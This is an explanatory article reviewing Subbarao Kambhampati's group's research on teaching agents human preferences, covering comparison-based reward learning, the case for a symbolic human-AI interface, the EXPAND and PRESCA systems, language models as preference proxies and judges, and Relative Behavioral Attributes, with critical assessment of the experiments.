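# Subbarao Kambhampati's group on learning rewards from human preferences

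## Ways to tell an agent what you want

Reward learning from human preferences uses machine-learning methods to teach a program what a person wants when the person cannot write it as a formula. The program is usually an agent, software that picks actions in a game, on a simulated road or inside a simulated body. Companies apply the same idea to chatbots in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits the chatbots to people's ratings of their answers.

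Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who once headed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), directs Yochan, a research group at Arizona State University working on AI systems that take the people around them into account. Between 2020 and 2024, he and colleagues including Lin Guan, Mudit Verma, Karthik Valmeekam, Sarath Sreedharan and Yantian Zha worked on how users can tell an agent what they want when they recognise good behaviour on sight, and can perhaps say a few things about it, but cannot write the rule that would produce it.

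### A humanoid that runs badly

Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, illustrate the difficulty with a simulated humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of test tasks. Engineers control such an agent through a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action. The agent learns a policy, its own rule for choosing an action in each state. When the policy runs, it leaves behind a trajectory: a recorded sequence of states, with or without the actions taken, that a person can watch as a clip. The sum of the rewards along the trajectory is its return, and training pushes the policy towards higher returns. (In training, later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones. The comparison formula below uses the plain sum.)

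The humanoid's hand-written reward combines explicit factors such as moving speed and control force. An agent that maximises it runs at the speed the designers set, but unnaturally. The learning has worked as intended, but the reward covers speed and effort, while a natural gait depends on many details of motion that people recognise easily and describe badly, so a user who wants the robot to walk like a person has no obvious term to add to the reward.

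In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips with each clip's return printed above it. In some pairs, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower return anyway, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy or indirect.

### Learning from comparisons

If people can judge clips of an agent's behaviour but can't write a reward function, one option is to infer the reward from their judgements. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), the approach behind RLHF, does this in a loop.

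1. *Query.* The learning program picks two clips, usually of the agent's own recent behaviour, and shows them to a person.
2. *Label.* The person chooses the first clip, the second, or neither. The program stores the answer as a pair of numbers: (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5).
3. *Probability.* A neural network, the reward model, gives a reward to every moment of both clips, and the program adds these up into two returns, R₁ and R₂. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the returns into the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

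   P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

4. *Loss.* The program compares that probability with the actual label through the cross-entropy loss. When the person chose the first clip, the loss is −ln P(first preferred). Training adjusts the network so that the loss falls.
5. *Policy training.* The agent trains on the learned reward as if an engineer had written it, produces new clips, and the loop starts again.

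Suppose the network predicts returns of 3 and 2 for two clips. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. If the person chooses the first, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chooses the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training adjusts the network much more. Had the network predicted returns of 5 and 2, the loss for the first choice would have been only 0.05, leaving little to correct.

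The formula uses only the difference between the returns, so returns of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73. This is one reason many rewards can fit the same labels. The label also doesn't include the reason for the choice. Someone who picks the quieter of two walks may have liked the soft footfall, the short step or the straight back, and the program has to learn which from more pairs.

Each choice between two clips supplies at most one bit of information, so even perfectly chosen questions need about ten answers to single out one behaviour among a thousand. Guan and colleagues say that in practice the standard method needs hundreds of labels from the user for each task, and they call binary labels an impoverished way for people to communicate preferences. They do not dispute that comparisons can express almost anything, but they object that the method treats every user as if they could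 do nothing except compare.

### What people can state and what they can only recognise

That complaint rests on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can state explicit knowledge in words or symbols, such as the rules of chess, a company's operating procedures, or the instruction to stay off the carpet. They can recognise or act on tacit knowledge without being able to spell it out, such as what a person's face looks like or what makes a walk natural. As the polymath Michael Polanyi said, "we can know more than we can tell."

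In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge*, a 2021 essay in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati argued that AI researchers had taken too far Polanyi's lesson that people know things they can't articulate. Early vision programs failed because engineers tried to write such knowledge down, and learning from examples fixed this. Researchers then began using examples to teach machines everything, including things people could simply have told them. He cites work that solved Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although its rules are simple and known. He compares such a system to a new employee who refuses all advice on procedure and insists on working it out by watching.

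Kambhampati blames this habit for problems of safety, bias and interpretability as well as inefficiency, since a system that builds its own representations from raw data has few in common with the people who must check it. One example is a commercially approved melanoma detector that could be misled by surgical markings on the skin next to harmless moles. The example fits his argument but doesn't establish it, because a detector can rely on the wrong cue for many reasons, and the essay doesn't show that explicit advice would have prevented this error.

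The essay ends by wishing for machines that know "when to take advice and when to learn." Most tasks that involve user preferences call for both, because, as Guan and colleagues point out, real objectives are rarely wholly explicit or wholly tacit. For example, the owner of a household humanoid may be unable to define a natural walk but still able to ask for softer, smaller steps at night.

### The case for a symbolic interface

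Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) present the group's general argument in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, a position paper for the AAAI conference of 2022. They start from the fact that modern agents learn internal representations that people cannot read, although people and agents still have to communicate. People could learn to read these representations, which the paper dismisses as a poor way to design our own future. The two sides could exchange raw data such as images, videos and motion trajectories, as they do when people compare clips for an agent. Or the agent could maintain a symbolic interface, a layer of concepts that people already understand, and use it to take advice and give explanations.

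Kambhampati and colleagues say that communicating only through raw data, such as clips and images, places an "intolerably high" cognitive load on people once tasks involve long sequences of decisions and a mixture of explicit and tacit knowledge. They suggest that this load may have led humans to evolve symbolic language. They add that people invent names even for mostly tacit skills, as basketball players do for their plays.

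The argument does not require the agent to reason in symbols. An agent could choose every action with a neural network and translate to and from symbols only when it communicates with people. The vocabulary has to come from people, because symbols an agent invents to make its own computation efficient have no particular reason to match the concepts people use.

On this account, the interface's ultimate purpose is to keep track of three models. The human's model covers their abilities, preferences and objectives. The agent's model drives its decisions. The third is a model of what the human expects of the agent, and it matters a good deal for advice because people choose their instructions based on what they think the agent will do with them.

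Later work on comparisons themselves supports that last point. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a labeller who must choose between a direct route along the edge of a cliff and a slower, safer one. The labeller prefers the direct route, believing that the trained car will drive perfectly. If the car drives imperfectly, that sensible-looking label has trained it to drive next to a cliff. A method that records only the label cannot detect the labeller's mistaken belief.

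Kambhampati and colleagues list three open problems for anyone who wants to build such an interface.

Designers have to collect a vocabulary. For everyday scenes, they can borrow one from existing systems that detect common objects and their relations. For specialised fields, they have to get one from users, developers or documents. A shared database of concepts could spread this work over many systems.

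Each concept needs to be grounded, which means linking it to the agent's data, for example with a classifier that detects whether the concept is present in an image. The grounding should match how the user would apply the word, so whoever supplies the concept may also have to supply positive and negative examples.

Finally, the vocabulary has to grow, since the first list will almost always be incomplete. The agent should detect when it lacks a concept and help the person supply it, perhaps by highlighting the part of the scene it cannot account for. With agents more capable than humans, the person may lack concepts that the agent has, and the agent would have to teach them.

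### How well the argument holds up

The paper's argument depends heavily on its claim about cognitive load, but the paper does not measure cognitive load. Later studies by other researchers offer some evidence, though all of them are small.

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants watched videos of a robot and gave feedback in several ways. Comparing every pair of 18 robot configurations would have taken 153 comparisons, but participants completed only about 41 within the 30-minute limit. Free feedback in speech or text scored lower than pairwise comparison on every scale of the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about perceived workload. This supports Kambhampati's side, but the study tested free feedback against exhaustive comparison, the most laborious form of the method. PbRL programs normally choose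 which pairs to ask about.

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) makes a fairer comparison. Over 20 rounds, users either chose between two robot motions or described in words how one motion should change. In a survey afterwards, the language method scored better on every attribute. With language, users watched one motion per round instead of two, which may account for part of the difference. Despite the better survey scores, users' ratings of the learned behaviour dropped between the fifth and tenth language query.

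However, comparing clips can become much less tedious without any symbols. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), users spent 21 minutes with a tool for comparing clips in groups and the same time with an ordinary pairwise tool. The group tool led to better policies in seven of ten sessions, with an average reward of 1,043 against 648. Some of the burden that the position paper attributes to raw clips evidently comes from showing them two at a time. Together, the studies make it plausible that people prefer words to long runs of comparisons, but calling those comparisons "intolerable" is still a rhetorical claim.

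Symbols can also fail when the system learns the wrong meaning for them. Suppose a classifier for "soft movement" has learned to detect slow movement. A user who asks for softness gets a sluggish robot and may take some time to work out why. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that any learned grounding will be "noisy at best" and ask that methods either tolerate the noise or go back to the user to resolve the mismatch.

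A missing concept can do more harm, because there may be no sign of a problem. If a person steers a robot around a wet patch on the floor, and the vocabulary contains "table" and "door" but not "wet", the agent may conclude that the person wants it to keep away from the table. The paper warns that a system can make this kind of error by settling on a hypothesis in the concepts it already has, and recommends that the agent always keep some uncertainty about what it has inferred. It also describes an earlier system by Sreedharan and colleagues that explains an agent's plans in the user's concepts and reports an incomplete vocabulary whenever it can find no explanation. That check would miss the error about the table, because avoiding the table explains the person's steering well enough.

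The group's broadest answer is that symbols supplement other channels rather than replace them. People would still give demonstrations, annotate images and compare clips. The group grants that comparison works for both explicit and tacit preferences, but calls it "wildly cumbersome" for explicit ones. This makes its position more modest and much easier to defend. Argument can't settle how much human effort a symbolic layer saves on a given task, but the group has tested this with several of its own systems. EXPAND, which the position paper presents as a case study, and PRESCA take advice about objects and concepts, while Relative Behavioral Attributes lets users adjust named qualities of behaviour.

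### Does plain language now do the job?

When the position paper appeared, engineers assembled symbolic vocabularies concept by concept. Users of large language models (LLMs) can now type any word they like. In the 2021 essay, Kambhampati considered the defence that pure learning might eventually produce systems able to take explicit advice. He answered "Perhaps", and added that AI was far from that point. Learning has since produced such systems, sooner than the essay suggested.

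Kambhampati attributes the change to LLMs having learned from what people had already told one another. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he called LLMs a rich source of approximate models of user preferences, provided that humans verify and refine those models, and joked that this was "avenging Polanyi's revenge". The abstract of a May 2025 talk, the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, repeats the view that LLMs are reversing AI's drift towards tacit knowledge and that their answers come without guarantees. These later remarks approach preferences through language models and are less sharply critical of RLHF than the 2022 paper with Guan and Valmeekam.

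*Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version. An LLM helps the user complete an unfinished request, once per problem. Separate programs check whether the resulting plan is correct, while LLMs may judge softer matters such as style and whether the plan respects the user's preferences. The title's claim that LLMs can't plan was based on GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and current models are far stronger.

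Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, show why a judge needs to assess how a robot carries out a task, as well as whether it succeeds. Many outcomes can satisfy an instruction, but the user would be happy with only some of them. For example, a robot told to hand over scissors can do so with the blades pointing at the person. The researchers collected 114 test cases of robots that reached the goal in an undesirable way and asked GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to criticise the videos. It caught 69% of the problems that human annotators had listed, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. Most of the errors came from describing events that were not in the video, which is another instance of the grounding problem. When the researchers told the model which of the events it mentioned had occurred, over 98% of its remaining criticisms were valid. They considered verbal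 criticism the most informative signal for the agent and reserved comparisons for subtle matters, such as choosing the least forceful of several ways to open a door.

Grounding is a problem even when both sides only exchange text. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities of an AI answer, such as factuality, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritised a quality did not give higher ratings to answers that scored well on a computed measure of it, but they did favour models that other people perceived as strong on it. So the stated priorities were meaningful, but the computed measures did not capture them. Concrete requests matched people's ratings better, as those who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight.

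People also change what they mean by a word as they use it. Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *What Do You Mean?*, had 36 participants talk with a conversational agent about ideas such as a "good" activity for a visiting friend. Participants revised their definitions in response to the agent's suggestions, particularly when it introduced a social situation, such as the friend's love of baking. An interface that fixed the meaning of "good" at the start would have served them poorly. But if the interface itself changes what users mean by "good", it is unclear whose preference the agent ends up learning.

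Users should not treat everything an LLM prints as part of the interface. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025), Kambhampati's group warns against treating the text a reasoning model produces before its answer as a meaningful explanation for the user. That text may help the model reach the answer without explaining anything.

Plain language has therefore replaced much of the work of collecting and extending a vocabulary. It has helped less with grounding that vocabulary, and it doesn't help with preferences people can't put into words. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) starts from the same trade-off between comparisons, which are easy to give but convey little, and language, which conveys more but is often ambiguous. Its method collects people's choices together with their reasons.

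### Which channel for which task

The choice depends mainly on what the user can put into words. Most tasks have both explicit and tacit parts, so a user may well need more than one method from this table.

| What the user can do | Suitable channel | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| State the whole objective precisely | A written reward function or a set of rules | The agent exploits whatever the rules leave out |
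| Describe most of it in ordinary words | Plain-language instructions, with corrections after seeing the result | Unstated preferences, and words the agent applies differently |
| Say which objects matter or what to avoid | Advice through objects and concepts | Detection errors and missing concepts |
| Say how the behaviour should change, without defining it | Named attributes, such as softness or step size | Someone must first label clips for each attribute |
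| Only recognise good behaviour on sight | Comparisons between clips | Many questions, and no reasons behind the answers |

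## Pointing at objects and naming what to avoid

Users who cannot describe good behaviour in full may still know which objects in a scene should affect a decision, or be able to name a place the agent should stay out of. The Yochan lab built EXPAND, which lets people point at objects, and PRESCA, which lets them name something to avoid. The lab later tested whether language models could give some of this advice in the user's place.

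### EXPAND: judgements with reasons attached

In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) started with a simple kind of feedback, in which a person watches an agent and marks single actions as good or bad. A mark alone doesn't show why the action was good or bad. In their example, a trainer approves of a self-driving car's decision to brake and also points out the stop sign. The trainer can do both without knowing the best steering angle. EXPAND, which the group presented at NeurIPS in 2021, learns from both the marks and the pointing.

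Every few games, the program replays a recent one as a video. The trainer presses one key for a good action and another for a bad one. Object-detection software has already drawn boxes around objects such as cars and lanes, so the trainer mainly removes irrelevant boxes and draws any missing ones. The program applies each judgement to the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds before the key press, on the assumption that the same objects mattered throughout.

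The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s. This value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and its best actions afterwards. The policy picks the action with the highest value. An action's *advantage* is its value minus that highest value, so it is zero for the action the policy picks and negative for the others.

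EXPAND's advantage loss turns each judgement into a correction of these values.

- When the trainer marks an action as good, the loss is the gap between the favourite action's value and the marked action's value. If the marked action is already the favourite, the loss is zero.
- When the trainer marks the favourite action as bad, the loss is Q(s, a) − (Q(s, a′) − 0.05), where a′ is the runner-up. Training pulls the bad action's value towards a point just below the runner-up's. If the bad action was not the favourite, the loss is zero.

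Suppose the network assigns a value of 1.2 to accelerating, 1.0 to braking, and less to every other action. Approval of braking gives a loss of 0.2, and disapproval of accelerating gives a loss of 1.2 − 0.95, or 0.25.

The boxes come in through blurring. For each judged frame x, the program makes five copies in which everything outside the boxes is blurry, each to a different degree. If M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and G(x) is the blurred frame, then:

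copy = M · x + (1 − M) · G(x)

(The equation printed in the paper has M and 1 − M the other way round, which would blur the marked objects. The paper's text and example picture both have the background blurred, so this version follows them.)

The program computes the advantage loss on the copies as well as on the original, so one judgement yields six training examples. It also adds an invariance loss, which is the average difference between the network's values for the original frame and for its copies, across all actions. This loss penalizes the network for relying on the scenery, as it does if blurring the scenery changes the value of braking. The invariance loss has a weight of 0.1, and the advantage loss has a weight of 1.

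Unlike preference-based reinforcement learning, EXPAND learns no separate reward model and still trains the network with the environment's own reward, such as the game score. The experiments therefore measure how much advice speeds up learning towards a goal the game already defines. Guan and colleagues suggest that the same feedback could convey preferences missing from the reward, but they did not test this.

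### Did pointing help?

Most of the tests used a simulated teacher. Previously trained agents judged the actions, and hand-written programs marked the relevant objects. The tasks were Pixel-Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi must deliver the right passenger, and four Atari games: Pong, Asterix, Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND learned a near-optimal policy with about 35% fewer samples than the methods that used only good and bad marks. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same agent with plain feedback. The program asked for feedback at fixed intervals, so using fewer samples also meant fewer judgements.

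A further comparison shows that the improvement depended on the objects the teacher marked. Blurring or cropping frames without regard to those marks did not help, and in some tasks it made the agent perform worse. Among other ways of using the marks, training a second network to predict the marked regions helped only in Pong, and forcing the agent's attention to match them failed in all five tasks.

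A simulated teacher spends no time drawing boxes, so the test with people matters more. Three graduate students trained agents to overtake cars in Enduro, with at most 30 minutes of interaction per run and three runs for each method. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with explanations, about 16% fewer than the 2,405 they gave without. (That is more than one a second, probably because each key press covered many frames.) The agents still learned clearly better with explanations. This is good evidence that pointing was worth the time, though it comes from one game in which software could highlight the cars and lanes automatically.

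### PRESCA: teaching the agent a missing concept

Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, wanted to let users state a lasting preference even when the agent has no concept for it. Their system, PRESCA, keeps a vocabulary of concepts it can recognise in images of the agent's world. If the user needs a missing concept, PRESCA learns a classifier for it by asking yes-or-no questions.

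The test case is a simplified Minecraft world on a 7 × 7 grid, where the agent must bring a ladder to a target. It can either craft a ladder from planks or enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but PRESCA can recognise "has broken ladder" and not "in storage area".

1. *Causal link.* The user says that the agent has to be in the storage area to get the broken ladder.
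2. *Seed examples.* The agent acts at random until "has broken ladder" changes from false to true. According to the user's link, the agent must have been in the storage area just before the change. The program collects 40 such states without asking anything.
3. *Informed queries.* The agent takes short random walks from the seed states, and the program asks the user whether each state along the way is in the storage area. Most are, because an agent usually needs a few steps to leave. For negative examples, the program asks about random states, most of which lie elsewhere. It continues until it has 100 positive and 200 negative examples.
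4. *Classifier.* A neural network learns from the answers to recognise the storage area.
5. *Penalty.* The agent trains on its original reward, minus 2 for each visit to a state that the classifier places in the storage area.

The causal link matters because the concept is rare. If one state in twenty were in the storage area, a program querying random states would need about 2,000 answers to find 100 positive examples.

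Sometimes the nearest known concept is further away. If PRESCA starts with only "has ladder", it must first learn "has broken ladder" and then work back to the storage area. The classifiers for these intermediate concepts only have to be good enough to find seed examples, so PRESCA trains them with less input from the user. For each concept, the user draws a box around the part that shows it in 15 images. PRESCA then searches a large set of unlabelled images for similar patches, labels the closest matches positive and the least similar images negative, and trains on these labels. Because the labels contain errors, PRESCA never uses them for the final concept. If the resulting classifier finds too few seed examples, PRESCA goes back to asking the user direct questions.

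| Known concept | Causal links to the storage area | Label queries | Boxes drawn | Label queries without the patch method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken ladder | 1 | 303 | None | Not applicable |
| Has ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder at target | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In all three settings, the agent delivered the ladder and avoided the storage area on all ten maps. The unmodified agent also delivered the ladder, but it broke the preference every time. This difference is partly due to the experiment's design, because Soni and colleagues gave the unmodified agent an extra reward of 2 for picking up the broken ladder. They reasonably wanted to be able to attribute any change in behaviour to PRESCA, but the unmodified agent's results don't show how often ordinary agents would break such a preference.

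The query counts come from tests in which a program played the user and answered every question correctly. The count of 303 is close to the 300 examples that the researchers had told the system to collect, and they did not look for the smallest number that would work with one causal link. They also did not run a version that asked about random states, so the experiment shows how many queries the patches saved but not how many the causal link saved.

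More importantly for its general argument, the group did not run comparison-based learning on this task. They say only that comparing clips would be more cumbersome and would arguably need much more feedback. That may be right, but 303 answers is hardly fewer than the "hundreds" of labels they object to elsewhere. A better defence of PRESCA is that its questions are easier, since each concerns a single image, and that later users can reuse the concept without teaching it again.

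### How the two methods fail

EXPAND depends on correct boxes. If the detector misses the passenger in Pixel-Taxi and the trainer doesn't notice, the program blurs the passenger along with the background and trains the agent to ignore the one object it needs. The trainer can correct boxes by hand. This problem did not arise in the simulated tests, because programs marked the objects. Even a correct box gives only part of the trainer's reason. If a trainer marks the car ahead, the box doesn't show whether the car's distance, speed or lane mattered.

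PRESCA depends on the user's account of cause and effect. Suppose there is also a broken ladder outside the storage area, and the user has forgotten it. PRESCA will accept states from the wrong place as seed examples without checking them, because the user said there was only one cause. Its random walks will then start in the wrong place too, and the user will have to answer "no" many times. When the user mentions several possible causes, PRESCA checks each seed example, which requires more questions.

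The penalty can also be too strong for a user who only meant "avoid it if you can." On a map with no planks, the agent could get a ladder only by going through the storage area. It would lose at least 4 for the two or more steps it spends there and gain 3 for the broken ladder and the goal, so it might learn to do nothing useful. Soni and colleagues assume that the agent can always reach the goal without violating the preference.

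A user may want the agent to visit a place rather than avoid one. For this case, Soni and colleagues propose adding a flag to the state that switches on at the first visit, and rewarding the agent once, when the flag switches on. They did not test this extension. Requests for softer or smaller steps are harder to handle, because those qualities vary by degree and PRESCA's concepts are either true or false.

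### Letting a language model answer for the person

Both systems still need hundreds or thousands of answers from someone. In *Preference Proxies*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023) asked whether LLMs could supply some of them. They gave eight GPT models three stories about robots and asked how a human observer would see the situation. GPT-4 gave the right answer for the right reason for two of them. In the third, a rescue commander sees two medical kits from above and cannot tell which is lighter. GPT-4 chose the lighter kit, using information the commander did not have.

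The models also listed seven sub-tasks that a human player would want a team to pursue in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Five of GPT-4's seven matched an expert list, and one of the other two was chopping onions, which the game's description does not mention. In a study with 17 people, participants rated the match between the model's list and their own at 3.8 out of 5. Verma and colleagues concluded that an LLM could be a proxy for human preferences but not a substitute. That seems fair for sub-tasks most players would think of, but the study did not test preferences specific to one person.

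Their follow-up, *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), was much less favourable. The researchers wrote 20 situations and asked questions such as whether an observer could tell where a robot was heading. GPT-4 did about as well as human participants. They then added a sentence saying the observer could not see the robot, and offered "Can't say" as an answer. GPT-4 got 19 of the 20 wrong. When 20 people watched a blurred video of one of these situations, 75% correctly chose "Can't say". The results are poor evidence about current models because those tested were from 2023, but the test is still sensible to run before relying on a model as a stand-in.

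The 2024 study of GPT-4V as a critic of robot videos, by Guan and colleagues, also found a practical problem. The model found fault with about 94% of the videos that showed good behaviour, so an agent that kept revising until the criticism ended would almost never finish. When people corrected its account of events, it judged 98% of the good videos correctly, but the share of bad videos it flagged fell from 93% to 78%.

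GPT-4V was better at comparing videos. It picked the good video over the bad one 96% of the time, but when both were good or both were bad, it nearly always reported a difference that wasn't there. This matters for preference learning because many pairs show behaviour of similar quality.

The researchers also connected the critic to a robot arm for five household tasks. After one criticism, the robot turned the scissors round before handing them over, and after about five rounds it learned to stop squashing bread. It never learned to let sauce drip off a spoon before moving the spoon. The critic's feedback identified the drips as a problem but didn't include an instruction to wait.

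### Vision-language models as judges since then

Researchers now use vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, to score robot behaviour during training. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 robot episodes, each with a human-checked progress score from 1 to 5. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini.

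They then trained a real robot arm with different judges and tested each result in 20 trials. With a person giving the rewards, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 75%. With RoboReward 8B it rose to 50%, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, to only 10%. On an easier task, opening a drawer, success reached 90% with the person, 80% with RoboReward and 45% with Gemini. So a model can already replace much of a person's labelling on some tasks, but the results depend heavily on which model is used.

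The wording of the task also affects the scores. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models the same clip with several wordings of the same instruction. For example, one version told the robot to pick up a radish and then put it in a pink bowl, and another began with "After picking radish". They counted how often a clip received both a failing and a passing score. When the wording switched between describing the action and describing the desired result, this happened for 61% of clips with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate for the smaller RoboReward 4B was only 9%.

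Special training may not carry over to new settings, though. RoboReward was trained on the same robot datasets that supplied the test clips. In *FailBench* (2026), every detector trained specifically on robot failures scored below all but the smallest general-purpose model. The models were reliable when they could infer failure from which object had moved, but were close to guessing when success depended on physical contact, as with a peg that stops just short of its hole. None exceeded 0.60 balanced accuracy on contact-heavy assembly tasks, where guessing would give 0.50.

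Most of this work measures only whether the robot completed the task. *RoboJev* (2026), for instance, trains its judge on one success-or-failure label per clip. Yet in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), human annotators rated many of one model's successful runs as low quality. A judge that checks only for success would reward those runs as highly as the good ones.

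## Turning named attributes of behaviour up and down

Someone who wants a robot to walk more quietly at night often can't say how softly it should step until they see it walk. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (ICLR 2023), Guan and colleagues let the user watch a clip and ask for "softer" or "smaller steps" until the behaviour is right. A relative behavioral attribute (RBA) is a named property that a clip can show more or less strongly.

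The idea comes from computer vision. In *Relative Attributes for Enhanced Human-Machine Communication*, Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) taught a program to judge which of two animals is furrier or which of two images is brighter. The program used a separate ranking function for each attribute. Guan and colleagues extended this from still images to clips, because a property like softness shows only over several moments.

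### The builder's job and the user's job

The method splits the work between two people. The builder, such as an engineer at a robot company, starts with clips of a task done in different ways and labels some of them by how strongly they show each attribute. The program uses these labels to learn a reward function that takes attributes as an extra input. A single network can then represent many rewards, such as one for soft, short steps and another for hard, long ones.

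The user does none of this labelling. The agent shows a clip, the user names the attributes to raise or lower, the program changes the reward's input, and the agent produces a new clip. Later users can adjust the same reward without new training labels. If a user asks for an attribute the builder left out, someone, sometimes the user, has to label clips for it.

The network learns what a natural walk looks like from the clips, so nobody has to define it, and the user sets only the named attributes. Guan and colleagues built two versions, RBA-Global and RBA-Local, which look the same to the user but learn different things.

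### RBA-Global: a score for every clip

RBA-Global first learns to score how strongly any clip shows any attribute.

1. *Rank.* The builder puts clips in order for each attribute, for example from the hardest walk to the softest.
2. *Score.* A network f gives a number to each state s for attribute a. The clip's strength S is the sum of these numbers:

   S(clip, a) = Σ f(s, a)

   The network learns from the builder's rankings through the Bradley-Terry formula, with strength in place of return.

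3. *Train the reward.* The program takes a random clip and uses its list of scores, v\*, as a target. It then draws two more clips and labels the one whose scores lie closer to v\* as preferred, unless the distances are almost equal. A second network learns a reward r(s, v\*) from these labels. This step needs no human input.

Suppose the target is a softness of −1.5 and a step size of 2.0. A clip with scores of −1.0 and 2.0 is 0.5 away from it, and a clip with scores of −1.5 and 3.2 is 1.2 away, so the program ranks the first clip higher.

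The second network is necessary because a strength score isn't a reward. For example, a softer walk is no better for someone who wants a brisk one. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that a single score from a robotic reward model may represent visual match, progress, preference or expected return, which are different things.

The user never sees the scores. The program uses binary search to find the ones the user wants, starting from the lowest and highest scores in the builder's clips and always trying the midpoint. Say softness runs from 0 to 16 and the user wants 11. The agent first shows a walk at 8. The user says "softer", which leaves 8 to 16, so the next walk is at 12. The user finds that too soft, which leaves 8 to 12. The agent tries 10, the user says "softer" again, and the fourth clip is at 11.

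An answer like "softer" carries little more information than a choice between two clips. The method is fast because the user only has to find a point on two or three scales that the program already knows. A program that learns only from comparisons also has to work out which features of the clips matter.

### RBA-Local: the smallest noticeable change

RBA-Global needs a fixed list of attributes because its reward takes a target score for each one. RBA-Local uses no target scores and instead learns to edit the clip the user has just watched. Its reward takes as inputs that clip, one attribute a, and a direction h ("more" or "less").

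For training, the builder supplies pairs of clips that differ in only one attribute, by the smallest change a person would notice. The program compares the second clip in each pair with other clips from the collection, most of which differ from the first clip too much or in the wrong way. It trains the reward, again with the Bradley-Terry formula, to give the second clip a higher total than the others.

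Since the reward handles one attribute at a time, a builder could in principle keep adding attributes to the same network. But the search is slower, because the user can only move in small steps. The pairs are also harder to collect than the rankings, and builders may disagree about what counts as the smallest noticeable change.

### The experiment

Guan and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated tasks with nine attributes in total:

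- *Walker*, a two-legged robot: step size and softness.
- *Manipulator*, an arm that lifts objects: speed and instability.
- *Lane-Change*, a car seen in images: sharpness of steering and distance to the following vehicle.
- *Snake*, a snake that folds and stretches to move: width of the bend, compression and speed.

For each task they drew 20 random targets that did not appear in the training clips. A simulated teacher answered in place of a user, judging each attribute by measurements. For softness, these were the robot's moving speed and the speed at which its feet landed. A trial succeeded if the behaviour came close enough to the target within 500 judgements, with a tolerance that divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten bands. In a second test, the bands were five to ten times narrower.

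The baseline was PbRL with ordinary comparisons. The researchers helped it by letting it choose from many ready-made behaviours instead of training a new policy after each answer, and reported its best result across several set-ups. Each cell below shows the success rate, then the average number of judgements in successful trials.

| Task | RBA-Global | RBA-Local | PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-Change | 95%, 4.0 | 70%, 7.1 | 100%, 162.3 |
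| Manipulator | 100%, 2.8 | 70%, 12.2 | 60%, 159.5 |
| Snake | 85%, 4.2 | 55%, 6.5 | 5%, no average |
| Walker | 100%, 3.8 | 95%, 5.5 | 100%, 84.6 |
| Lane-Change, narrow bands | 60%, 6.8 | 25%, 5.0 | 35%, 286.2 |
| Manipulator, narrow bands | 80%, 7.0 | 45%, 19.4 | 15%, 81.3 |
| Snake, narrow bands | 55%, 8.0 | 30%, 8.2 | 5%, no average |
| Walker, narrow bands | 70%, 7.3 | 40%, 9.4 | 35%, 288.0 |

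RBA-Global's numbers are about what binary search should give. Finding one band in five to ten takes around three halvings, and finding one in 25 to 100 takes five to seven. So the search worked as designed whenever the reward did. But success fell a lot when the bands were narrow, which matters for anyone who needs precise control.

The averages leave out failed trials, so they can be misleading. PbRL's average on Manipulator falls from about 160 judgements to 81 when the bands narrow, but only three of its 20 trials succeeded with the narrower bands. RBA-Local's average of 5.0 on the stricter Lane-Change test comes from five trials.

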